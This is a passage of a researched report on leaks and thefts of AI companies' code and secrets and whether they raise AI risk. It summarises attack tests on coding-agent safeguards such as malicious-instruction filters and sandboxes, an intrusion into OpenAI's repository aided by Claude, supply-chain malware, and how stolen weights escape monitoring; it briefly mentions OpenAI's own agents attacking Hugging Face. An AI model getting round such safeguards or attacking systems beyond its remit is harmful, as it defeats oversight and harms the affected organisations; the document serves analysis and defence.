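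These objections cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptional, but they shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on hidden code. If cheap models can find the same flaws, more attackers can find them. If most of the 23,019 flaws are real, people are now finding flaws much faster than they repair them. Secrecy would then give developers more time, which helps only if they use it to make repairs.

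In spring 2026, NHS England, which runs England's health service, told its technology teams to make their public code repositories private by 11 May and named Mythos as a key concern. In internal guidance quoted in mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears*, it argued that public code can reveal design decisions and configuration details that new models can exploit.

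Three days after that deadline, the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They attributed most of the risk to weaknesses in systems and to slow repairs. They wrote that publishing code creates no weaknesses, but that it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. Their main recommendation, quoted in Willison's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), was "Keep open by default", with closure as a deliberate exception.

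In *Open by Default After AI*, Kimmich and John (2026) saw no evidence that the NHS closures had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers. They wrote for the Open Source Security Foundation, which favors openness. Terence Eden, who had worked on technology for the health service, argued in a post excerpted in LWN's *Eden* that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance and design work that could not realistically cause a security incident.

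That last point doesn't apply to Claude Code, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. The government's reasoning does apply, although the word "modestly" is based on user research rather than a count of attacks.

### What outsiders can check

Readable code also helps people check a company's claims. In published comparisons, open and closed harnesses differ most clearly on this point. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 products, such as limits on network access and filters for malicious instructions. Two researchers and three AI models rated each case independently from the documentation and any available code. The raters could not establish whether a mechanism existed, or whether it was on by default, in 53.1 percent of cases for closed products, compared with 15.9 percent for open ones. They could not establish this for filters against malicious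 instructions in any of the 13 closed products.

These figures measure how much an outsider can find out, and a closed product may have excellent protections that nobody outside can confirm. The attack tests do not show how well closed products are protected, because they covered only harnesses whose source was available, including Claude Code through its leaked copy. They do compare a harness that Anthropic wrote in private with two that OpenAI and Google developed in public. The table gives the share of attack checks that succeeded in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, first with a control off and then on.

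| Control | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which files the agent may use | 97.5% → 97.5% | 100% → 0% | 95.0% (always on) |
| Only listed commands run freely | 100% → 23.3% | 95.0% → 80.0% | 100% → 41.7% |
| Limits on network access | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 25.0% → 0% |
| Limits on external tools | 81.7% → 66.7% | 100% → 48.3% | 30.0% → 6.7% |

Neither approach has a consistent advantage here. Codex CLI's file limits stopped every attack, while Claude Code's made no difference. Claude Code did much better than Codex CLI with lists of permitted commands. Each row is based on only two to four tasks, and the numbers might have been different with another model.

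Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, ran a separate set of 23 tests, in which a higher score is better. With every action allowed by default, Claude Code scored 60.9 percent, the open-source harness Pi 52.3 percent and Codex 45.7 percent. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the gap between them may have come from the models. Adding ready-made protections, such as a sandbox and a scanner for malicious skills, raised the scores to 87.0, 78.3 and 69.6 percent. Each harness gained 24 to 26 points, more than the original 15-point gap between the best and worst. For an organisation choosing a coding agent, this suggests that how it configures the agent matters more than whether the source is public.

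Scrutiny helps users only if the developer acts on it. Anthropic appears to have taken only days to fix the flaw that Adversa AI described, but it rejected Phoenix Security's reports, and outsiders who disagree can't submit a fix to a private repository. A company could provide much of the benefit without publishing its source. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers describe, for each version, which protections exist, which are on by default and what they cover, and that the program show users the settings in force.

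A leaked copy is a poor basis for checking Anthropic's claims, because it captures one version of a program that keeps changing. The leak exposed Claude Code 2.1.88, but the stable version was 2.1.167 by the time Gore ran his tests. Anyone relying on the leaked copy may be reading code that customers no longer run.

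## Research code taken from or reached inside AI companies

Customers install Claude Code on their own computers, so one bad release exposed its source code. Research code stays inside the company that wrote it, so outsiders usually see it only if someone breaks in or an employee takes it out. Both have happened at large AI developers, and the public often knows more about how the material got out than about what it contained.

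### OpenAI's main repository

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used an OpenAI employee's account to reach a private repository called Monorepo. A flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum, combined with a mistake in the company's sign-in system, let them get into employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there to the code.

The name is also a general term for a single repository that holds many projects. Unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint carried, that this one is a large store of the algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. They did not think it held model weights. The researchers couldn't confirm either claim because they had deliberately avoided sensitive material.

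Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb (2026) writes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. The Journal wrote that they were able to read files and stopped when they realised that they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and metadata (information about files, not their contents). These accounts are closer than they look, because a record of a code change normally shows the lines that an engineer altered, so the researchers may have seen fragments of source code without opening a source file. None of the accounts suggests that they copied the repository.

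An intruder with other intentions could have read far more. Plumb explains that OpenAI keeps Monorepo on GitHub, where read permission covers a whole repository rather than single folders. Changing the code is harder, because a company can require its engineers to review each proposed change first. The researchers proposed one change, which would have added their team's name to a documentation file as proof of access, and OpenAI did not accept it. A malicious change that passed review would threaten the integrity of OpenAI's systems.

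According to the researchers' timeline in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they broke into the forum early on 25 July and sent OpenAI a first report within a few hours. They took over the employee's account only after sending that report, to demonstrate how far the flaw reached. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side roughly 14 hours after the first report. On 1 September it paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said that the programme excluded testing of the forum, and that the payment was for the flaw in its own system, not for the researchers' actions against the forum.

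Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, gives different dates for the events, 23 and 24 June. But she also writes that the breakthrough came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which was in late July, so the June dates are almost certainly a slip.

It is not known whether anyone else used the same route earlier. Deutscher reported that the developers of an image-processing tool the forum used had fixed the flaw about a year before, but that the forum software had not adopted the fix, so the forum may have been open to attack for months. OpenAI's finding of "limited reads" would rule out an earlier intruder only if its review covered that whole period, and the published statement includes no dates.

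The work also required less expertise than such an intrusion once did. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库*. This somewhat understates the team's advantages, since it specialises in finding such flaws and had a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to qualified security practitioners. But the security company ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals sell access to such accounts for as little as $800.

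OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the Journal that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after this intrusion and an attack by its own agents on the company Hugging Face, also in July. He said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues", but he did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved research code.

OpenAI had lost technical secrets before, without losing any code. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not announce the breach publicly, because no customer or partner information was involved. It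 believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. It remains unknown what the employees had written in those discussions. The case supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point that a company cannot protect algorithmic secrets by locking down its code alone.

### Mistral's stolen repositories

A criminal group called TeamPCP copied code from Mistral and, in May 2026, advertised about 450 of the company's private repositories for $25,000. TechRadar reported that the group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. The group said the files included code for training, fine-tuning (further training a finished model for a particular purpose), benchmarking and running models.

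The list of file names partly supports that description. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* found names that refer to internal tools for inference (running a trained model) and fine-tuning, and one that refers to a security evaluation of a chatbot. Other names suggest software for finance, law and customer service, and one appears to concern a tender for the drug company Pfizer. According to Mistral's spokesperson, the sample the attackers supplied did not come from any of the research tools. It contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

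A repository's name, even if genuine, is weak evidence of its contents. Mistral publishes tools called mistral-inference and mistral-finetune, and the internal versions might contain years of unpublished improvements or differ only in minor settings. The total size is more informative. About 5 GB across 450 repositories averages some 11 MB each, which is normal for code and documents, but 5 GB is far too small to hold the weights of a large model.

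Mistral told the press that attackers had compromised a codebase management system and briefly contaminated some of its software packages. It said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were untouched. Mistral AI's customer advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), traced the incident to one developer's device and reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The advisory does not mention stolen repositories.

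The two statements can both be true. The advisory was meant to tell customers which packages to remove, and Mistral may use "infrastructure" to mean the servers that run its models. But a customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that anyone had taken code. Mistral also did not explain publicly what makes a repository "core", so its assurance doesn't establish whether the thieves obtained any training methods. The sellers' advertisement doesn't establish this either, since the sellers wanted a high price.

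The theft began when TeamPCP tampered with TanStack, a widely used set of free tools for building websites, and used it to spread a self-copying program called Mini Shai-Hulud. The program collected passwords and keys from developers' machines, and the attackers used such credentials to publish altered versions of other packages. These included nine versions of Mistral's packages on npm and one on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, all available for a few hours on 11 and 12 May. According to Mistral AI, the npm versions could not run their malicious code because a file was missing. The PyPI version worked on Linux computers, where it searched for credentials as soon as a program loaded the package. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May without publishing a count of affected customers.

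The same campaign reached OpenAI. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reported that the attackers compromised the systems of two employees who had access to what the company called a limited set of internal source-code repositories. They also obtained credentials for some other repositories, but there was no sign at the time that anyone had used them. OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates and told users of its Mac applications to update them. This happened about ten weeks before Hacktron's researchers reached Monorepo by an unrelated route.

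TeamPCP does not seem to have singled out AI companies for their methods. *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the security company Socket counted about 20 waves of attacks and more than 500 altered tools and packages. The victims included the European Commission's public website and GitHub, which found that intruders had accessed about 3,800 of its internal repositories. GitHub said these held its own code, not its customers' projects. The distinction matters to AI developers because some, including OpenAI, keep their private code on GitHub.

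### The second sale and the arrests

On 17 September someone posted an offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum. The next day, Mistral denied any new intrusion, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026) observed in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the material for sale looked much like the code stolen in May.

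A resale is the simpler explanation. Files dated after the May breach would be evidence against it, because they did not exist when the first thieves copied the code. If the seller was offering the May files, the promise of a single buyer did not keep them with one person.

*Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026) reported that Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August. Prosecutors accuse them of being core members of TeamPCP. The Australian Federal Police, which worked with the FBI, attributes to the group attacks on more than a thousand organisations and the theft of credentials from over half a million users. The September offer came three weeks after the arrests, so other people may hold the files.

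### Linwei Ding and Google's training systems

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, had legitimate access to confidential information about the computers Google uses to train its models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. They showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

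The files concerned the hardware and software used for training rather than any particular model. They covered Google's specialised AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Someone could use this information to plan or improve a large computing cluster, but would still need to buy or manufacture the chips.

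While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document from November 2023, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, referred to experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This shows what he hoped to do, but not that Zhisuan built such a platform. Prosecutors did not have to prove that it had in order to convict him of theft.

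A jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quoted an FBI official who called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

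Chhabria ruled that the evidence was too weak to show that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a Chinese state programme for attracting overseas experts until late 2023, so the application was at best indirect evidence of his intent when he copied the files.

The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

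Ding was still appealing his conviction in October when the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had stolen trade secrets to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that the complaint also alleges that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

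xAI's description of the material is unusually specific. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer whose posts on the dispute appear in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, lists what the company called its secrets in a later complaint against OpenAI. They include Grok's full source code and architecture, its methods of training and fine-tuning, and its "safety tuning protocols". If Li did take all of this, he had information on how xAI trains Grok to behave safely, which was not among the secrets described in Ding's case. xAI did not claim that he took Grok's weights.

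The FBI was already investigating Li when xAI sued. According to his court filings, agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before and seized phones and computers. *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025, after Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that it could do so. The order required Li to hand over devices and accounts and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. His lawyer objected that parts of such an order might force Li to incriminate himself.

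xAI sued OpenAI separately that September and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, allowed xAI to try again, and dismissed the new version on 15 June, this time permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets. xAI had pointed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, but Lin considered questions about a candidate's past work a routine part of hiring. OpenAI maintains that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*.

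The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took the code. In autumn 2025, xAI's separate suit against Li was still in disputes over evidence, and Li was under criminal investigation.

Proof that material was stolen would not establish whether a rival had used it. Tishler points out that courts often infer use from visible features of a competitor's product. In one case, a program had the same odd bugs as the original. In another, a self-driving car company demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee left its competitor, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. Such signs are harder to find in a language model, because training code leaves no obvious trace in the finished product and every large developer keeps releasing models with new abilities.

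## Whether stolen training methods raise the risk from AI

Even if a rival used stolen training methods, showing that the theft made AI more dangerous requires a further argument. Usually, the argument is that unpublished methods reduce the computing power, or compute, that a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, so a thief who obtains them needs less compute too. More organisations can then build models with dangerous abilities, and build them sooner, and some will take less care over safeguards than the original developer. The original developer also loses part of its lead, and with it time it could have used to make its models safe.

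Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a strong version of this view. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to The Indian Express. He later argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* that developers must protect their algorithmic secrets years before they protect model weights to the same degree, because they are already working out the methods for far more capable systems. He expected these breakthroughs to matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

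*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if dangerous models need less and less compute, people will be able to train them on small clusters that no government monitors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that developers probably neglect the security of algorithmic secrets more than that of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI spread, calling the question "highly contested".

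### What a year of methods is worth

Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a rival uses methods that are a year behind. If better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, the rival needs 3 × 10²⁶ to match the model. If it steals all of that year's improvements, it needs only 10²⁶. If the yearly factor is six, the theft reduces the requirement from 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶.

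The saving can also be expressed as time. Suppose the rival can run 10²⁶ operations today. Without the theft, it could catch up with the leader's current model in a year if its own methods improved threefold a year, as the leader's do. It would catch up sooner if it also bought more hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. A rival that matched this growth would gain 3 × 5 = 15-fold a year from methods and hardware combined, and would close a threefold gap in ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months.

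| Improvement in methods per year | Operations needed without the theft | Operations needed with it | Time saved if the rival's compute stays constant | Time saved if its compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 12 months | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 12 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 12 months | 9 months |

The pace of progress greatly affects how much compute a rival saves by stealing training methods, but has much less effect on how much time it saves. The gain also happens only once, so a year later the rival will be behind again unless it has learned to improve the methods itself or stolen another set.

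Aschenbrenner's comparison with larger clusters holds only if the stolen secrets contain more than a year of ordinary progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years and a hundredfold saving more than four. If it improves sixfold a year, the tenfold saving takes about 15 months and the hundredfold saving about 31. However, he was thinking of a single exceptional advance, the successor to current language models. Past averages can't show whether some developer has one.

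### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Their confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the yearly gain between about 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

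The sixfold figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of ability, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year. The plausible range for this factor is 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain. Estimates of k from one family of Meta's models gave a fourfold gain per year, while those from another gave a twentyfold gain.

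*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of ability, the author tracked the least compute that had yet produced a model at that level. This minimum fell 60-fold per year on a weighted average of the levels, and 16-fold at the median. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two or three models. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

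Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such scattered results made the method unreliable. He also objected that two inefficient models had driven the result, but dropped this point after the author removed them and still got estimates of 16-fold to 44-fold. He agreed that threefold was too low an estimate of how fast followers catch up.

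There is good evidence that better methods and data save compute, but nobody can say with confidence how much. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ho's best guess is a tenfold saving each year, with a range of 2 to 50. Ho describes the evidence in this area as "pretty shoddy".

None of these estimates measures what a thief would gain, because all of them include methods that anyone could read about. MIRI's estimate also includes savings from distillation and from simply knowing that something is possible. Followers have less need to steal if they can cut their costs quickly in these ways.

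### Which gains are secret, and who can use them

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the gains came from. Earlier work had estimated the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they removed recent improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They found the likely explanation by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, outperformed the older LSTM design by a wider margin as compute increased.

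Extrapolating from these tests, they attributed 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to Transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the better balance in 2022. If this analysis is right, the methods behind the largest gains of the period were public, and developers with the most compute benefited most from them. A thief with a small cluster would gain much less from such a method than a large company.

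The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions are extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger than the tests. Developers have also become more secretive since 2022, so the openness of earlier breakthroughs is weak evidence of where the next one will appear.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the leading models. Company advantages mattered more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others.

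This suggests that stolen methods would help a rival build cheap, fairly capable models more than they would help it overtake the leader. The estimates for individual companies look less trustworthy. Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers and the Chinese developer DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient, yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek as their example of a company that did more with fewer resources.

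### Code without data, chips and people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe could still sell it to someone who has them.

Compute is the hardest of the three to obtain by stealing files. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. If their methods trail by the same amount, stealing seven months of progress would cut the compute they need by a factor of 1.9 if methods become three times as efficient each year, or 2.8 if they become six times as efficient. Either saving would be useful, but neither would make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

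Stolen code is also less valuable without the data used with it. Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A thief can copy a program that filters web pages, but can copy the examples that experts wrote for the developer only if they were stored in the same place. If half of a threefold gain, in multiplicative terms, depends on data the thief doesn't have, the theft reduces the computation needed by a factor of √3 instead of 3. The rival in the example then needs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁶.

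Tacit knowledge is what experienced staff know but haven't written down, such as which warning signs in a training run they can ignore. Mertens and colleagues provide indirect evidence that written methods don't guarantee results. Even after allowing for release dates and differences between developers, they found that models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects models built for special purposes, but some probably reflects skill and luck.

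The risk depends partly on the type of theft. An employee who leaves with files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, also takes years of experience, whereas an outsider who copies a repository has to work out what it means. AI is probably narrowing this difference. The Indian Express reported that the density of OpenAI's main repository may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. It is uncertain whether an agent could also supply the missing experience.

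### How long a method stays secret

Stealing a training method only lets a rival learn it sooner. If the method would have become known in three months anyway, the thief gains at most three months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

Several industry observers expect the shorter end of the range. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that people change companies all the time and take secrets with them. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff. By contrast, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, write that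 stolen secrets can save a competitor years of work and billions of dollars. They are lawyers who advise companies on how to prevent such losses, and their estimate is not based on measurements.

How much a thief gains also depends on the age of what was taken. Code for a released model contains older methods, while code for current experiments may contain methods that future models will use. Those methods would be mixed with many ideas that will fail, and the code alone may not show which ones worked. It is hard to judge how much a thief would have gained from the OpenAI repository that outside researchers reached. It reportedly held algorithmic secrets, but OpenAI later said that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls.

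Research notes and conversations may be more revealing than code, because staff use them to discuss results. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack, and has since restricted access to sensitive work. In late October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic account records. That same month, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

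### Copying abilities without code

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival copy some of that model's abilities without learning how the developer produced them. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. If better training methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer would need about three years to save that much.

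DistilBERT's developers had open access to the model they copied. A rival that wants to distil a commercial model has to buy the answers or get them through accounts that the operator may close, and it may not see the model's full reasoning, which companies try to hide. The leaked source of Claude Code contained features designed to disrupt such copying. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction", a process that condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move records of reasoning from one model to another without any source code, which could have made distillation cheaper.

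Distillation makes a code leak less important because it gives rivals another way to catch up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. But it doesn't fully substitute for stolen methods, because a distilled model depends on the model it copies and the copier has to start again with each new generation. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, including models better than the victim's. A rival that wants to lead therefore has more reason to steal methods than one that only wants to follow closely, which could manage with distillation.

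### From cheaper models to dangerous ones

Cheaper training raises the risk from misuse only if it lets people build dangerous models they otherwise could not. In the simplest version of this worry, which Ho describes, novices will have enough compute to train models that can help them develop biological weapons soon after leading models gain that ability. *The Closing Window* considers the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, so governments could no longer control AI by monitoring compute.

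How soon this might happen depends heavily on the pace of progress. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a thousandth of that after about six years if efficiency tripled each year, four years if it rose sixfold each year, or 20 months if it rose 60-fold each year. These estimates assume that methods save as much on small clusters as on large ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked the data to test it, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against it. A theft would bring the dates forward by at most the time the methods would otherwise have stayed secret.

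Small groups have a quicker route to a stronger model through methods that improve it after its main training, for example by training it further on a narrow task or by giving it better instructions and tools. These methods cost little and work on models that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out because a small team, or even one person, could use them to strengthen such a model. For misuse by people without large computing clusters, a few pages describing these methods may matter more than the complete code for training a large model from scratch.

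This step in the argument rests mostly on judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to quantify the harm from any particular theft, and investigators have not traced a dangerous model to stolen methods in any of the known cases. A thief's model is likely to have weaker safeguards if the buyer is a criminal group, but this is less likely if the buyer is a company that wants to sell to businesses. The stolen files might include methods for making models refuse dangerous requests, although the thief could choose not to use them.

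### The leader's lost time

A theft could also reduce safety by making the original developer hurry. A developer that is a year ahead can delay a release for months to test a model and still be first. If a rival catches up, a developer that delays that long may lose customers or, in the view of some governments, a strategic advantage. It may therefore test less, even if the thief is not reckless.

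Stolen training methods would add much more pressure to hurry if one developer were far ahead of the others. Brundage thinks that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of language model, and Ho, Denain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from benchmark scores. When several companies are this close, they already have reason to hurry, so a theft by one more rival changes little.

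The American lead over China is somewhat larger, but hard to measure. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not measure the capabilities Amodei meant, and Axios did not connect Moonshot's progress to any theft.

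The developer must also have been willing to use its lead for safety work. The evidence for this is thin, and outsiders can't tell what a company would have done with six more months. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was talking about protection against spies, but a company that won't slow down to protect its secrets may not slow down for safety tests either. If competition is what stops it from slowing down, though, a longer lead would help.

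### The case for letting methods spread

Some people think that wider access to training methods lowers the risk from AI. If one company or government controlled far better models than everyone else, it could use them to gain power that no one could check. On this view, secrecy adds to the danger, and a leak that lets others catch up reduces it.

The benefit depends on who receives the methods. Publication lets everyone use them, including universities and small companies. A private sale, or theft by a state, gives them to one more party, which may also keep them secret. Compute limits the benefit too. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. If so, sharing or stealing secrets would do little to weaken a developer that owns the largest clusters or to help a thief with small ones.

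Safety methods can spread in the same way as methods for making models more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have made every later model both more useful and better at following its developer's intentions, so it is hard to say whether the theft would have made the world safer.

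A developer can help others build safer models without a leak, by publishing its safety methods and keeping the rest private. It can also explain what a method is for and where it fails, which someone reading stolen code would have to guess. Publication has a drawback when a safety method also makes models more capable, because competitors then get both benefits.

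## How a leak of model weights differs

Someone who steals a model's weights has a trained model, while a rival who steals only training methods still has to train one. At first, the stolen copy has the same abilities as the original and refuses the same requests, and the developer's customers notice no change. But the developer doesn't control the copy, so every safeguard that depended on running the model on the developer's own servers no longer applies to it.

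### What the holder can do

A thief who runs the weights on other hardware avoids the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The thief can also retrain the model without the limits the developer places on retraining by customers.

The loss is also permanent. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), warned that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once the public can download its weights. If a single thief has the weights, police might seize that copy, but they could not be sure it was the only one.

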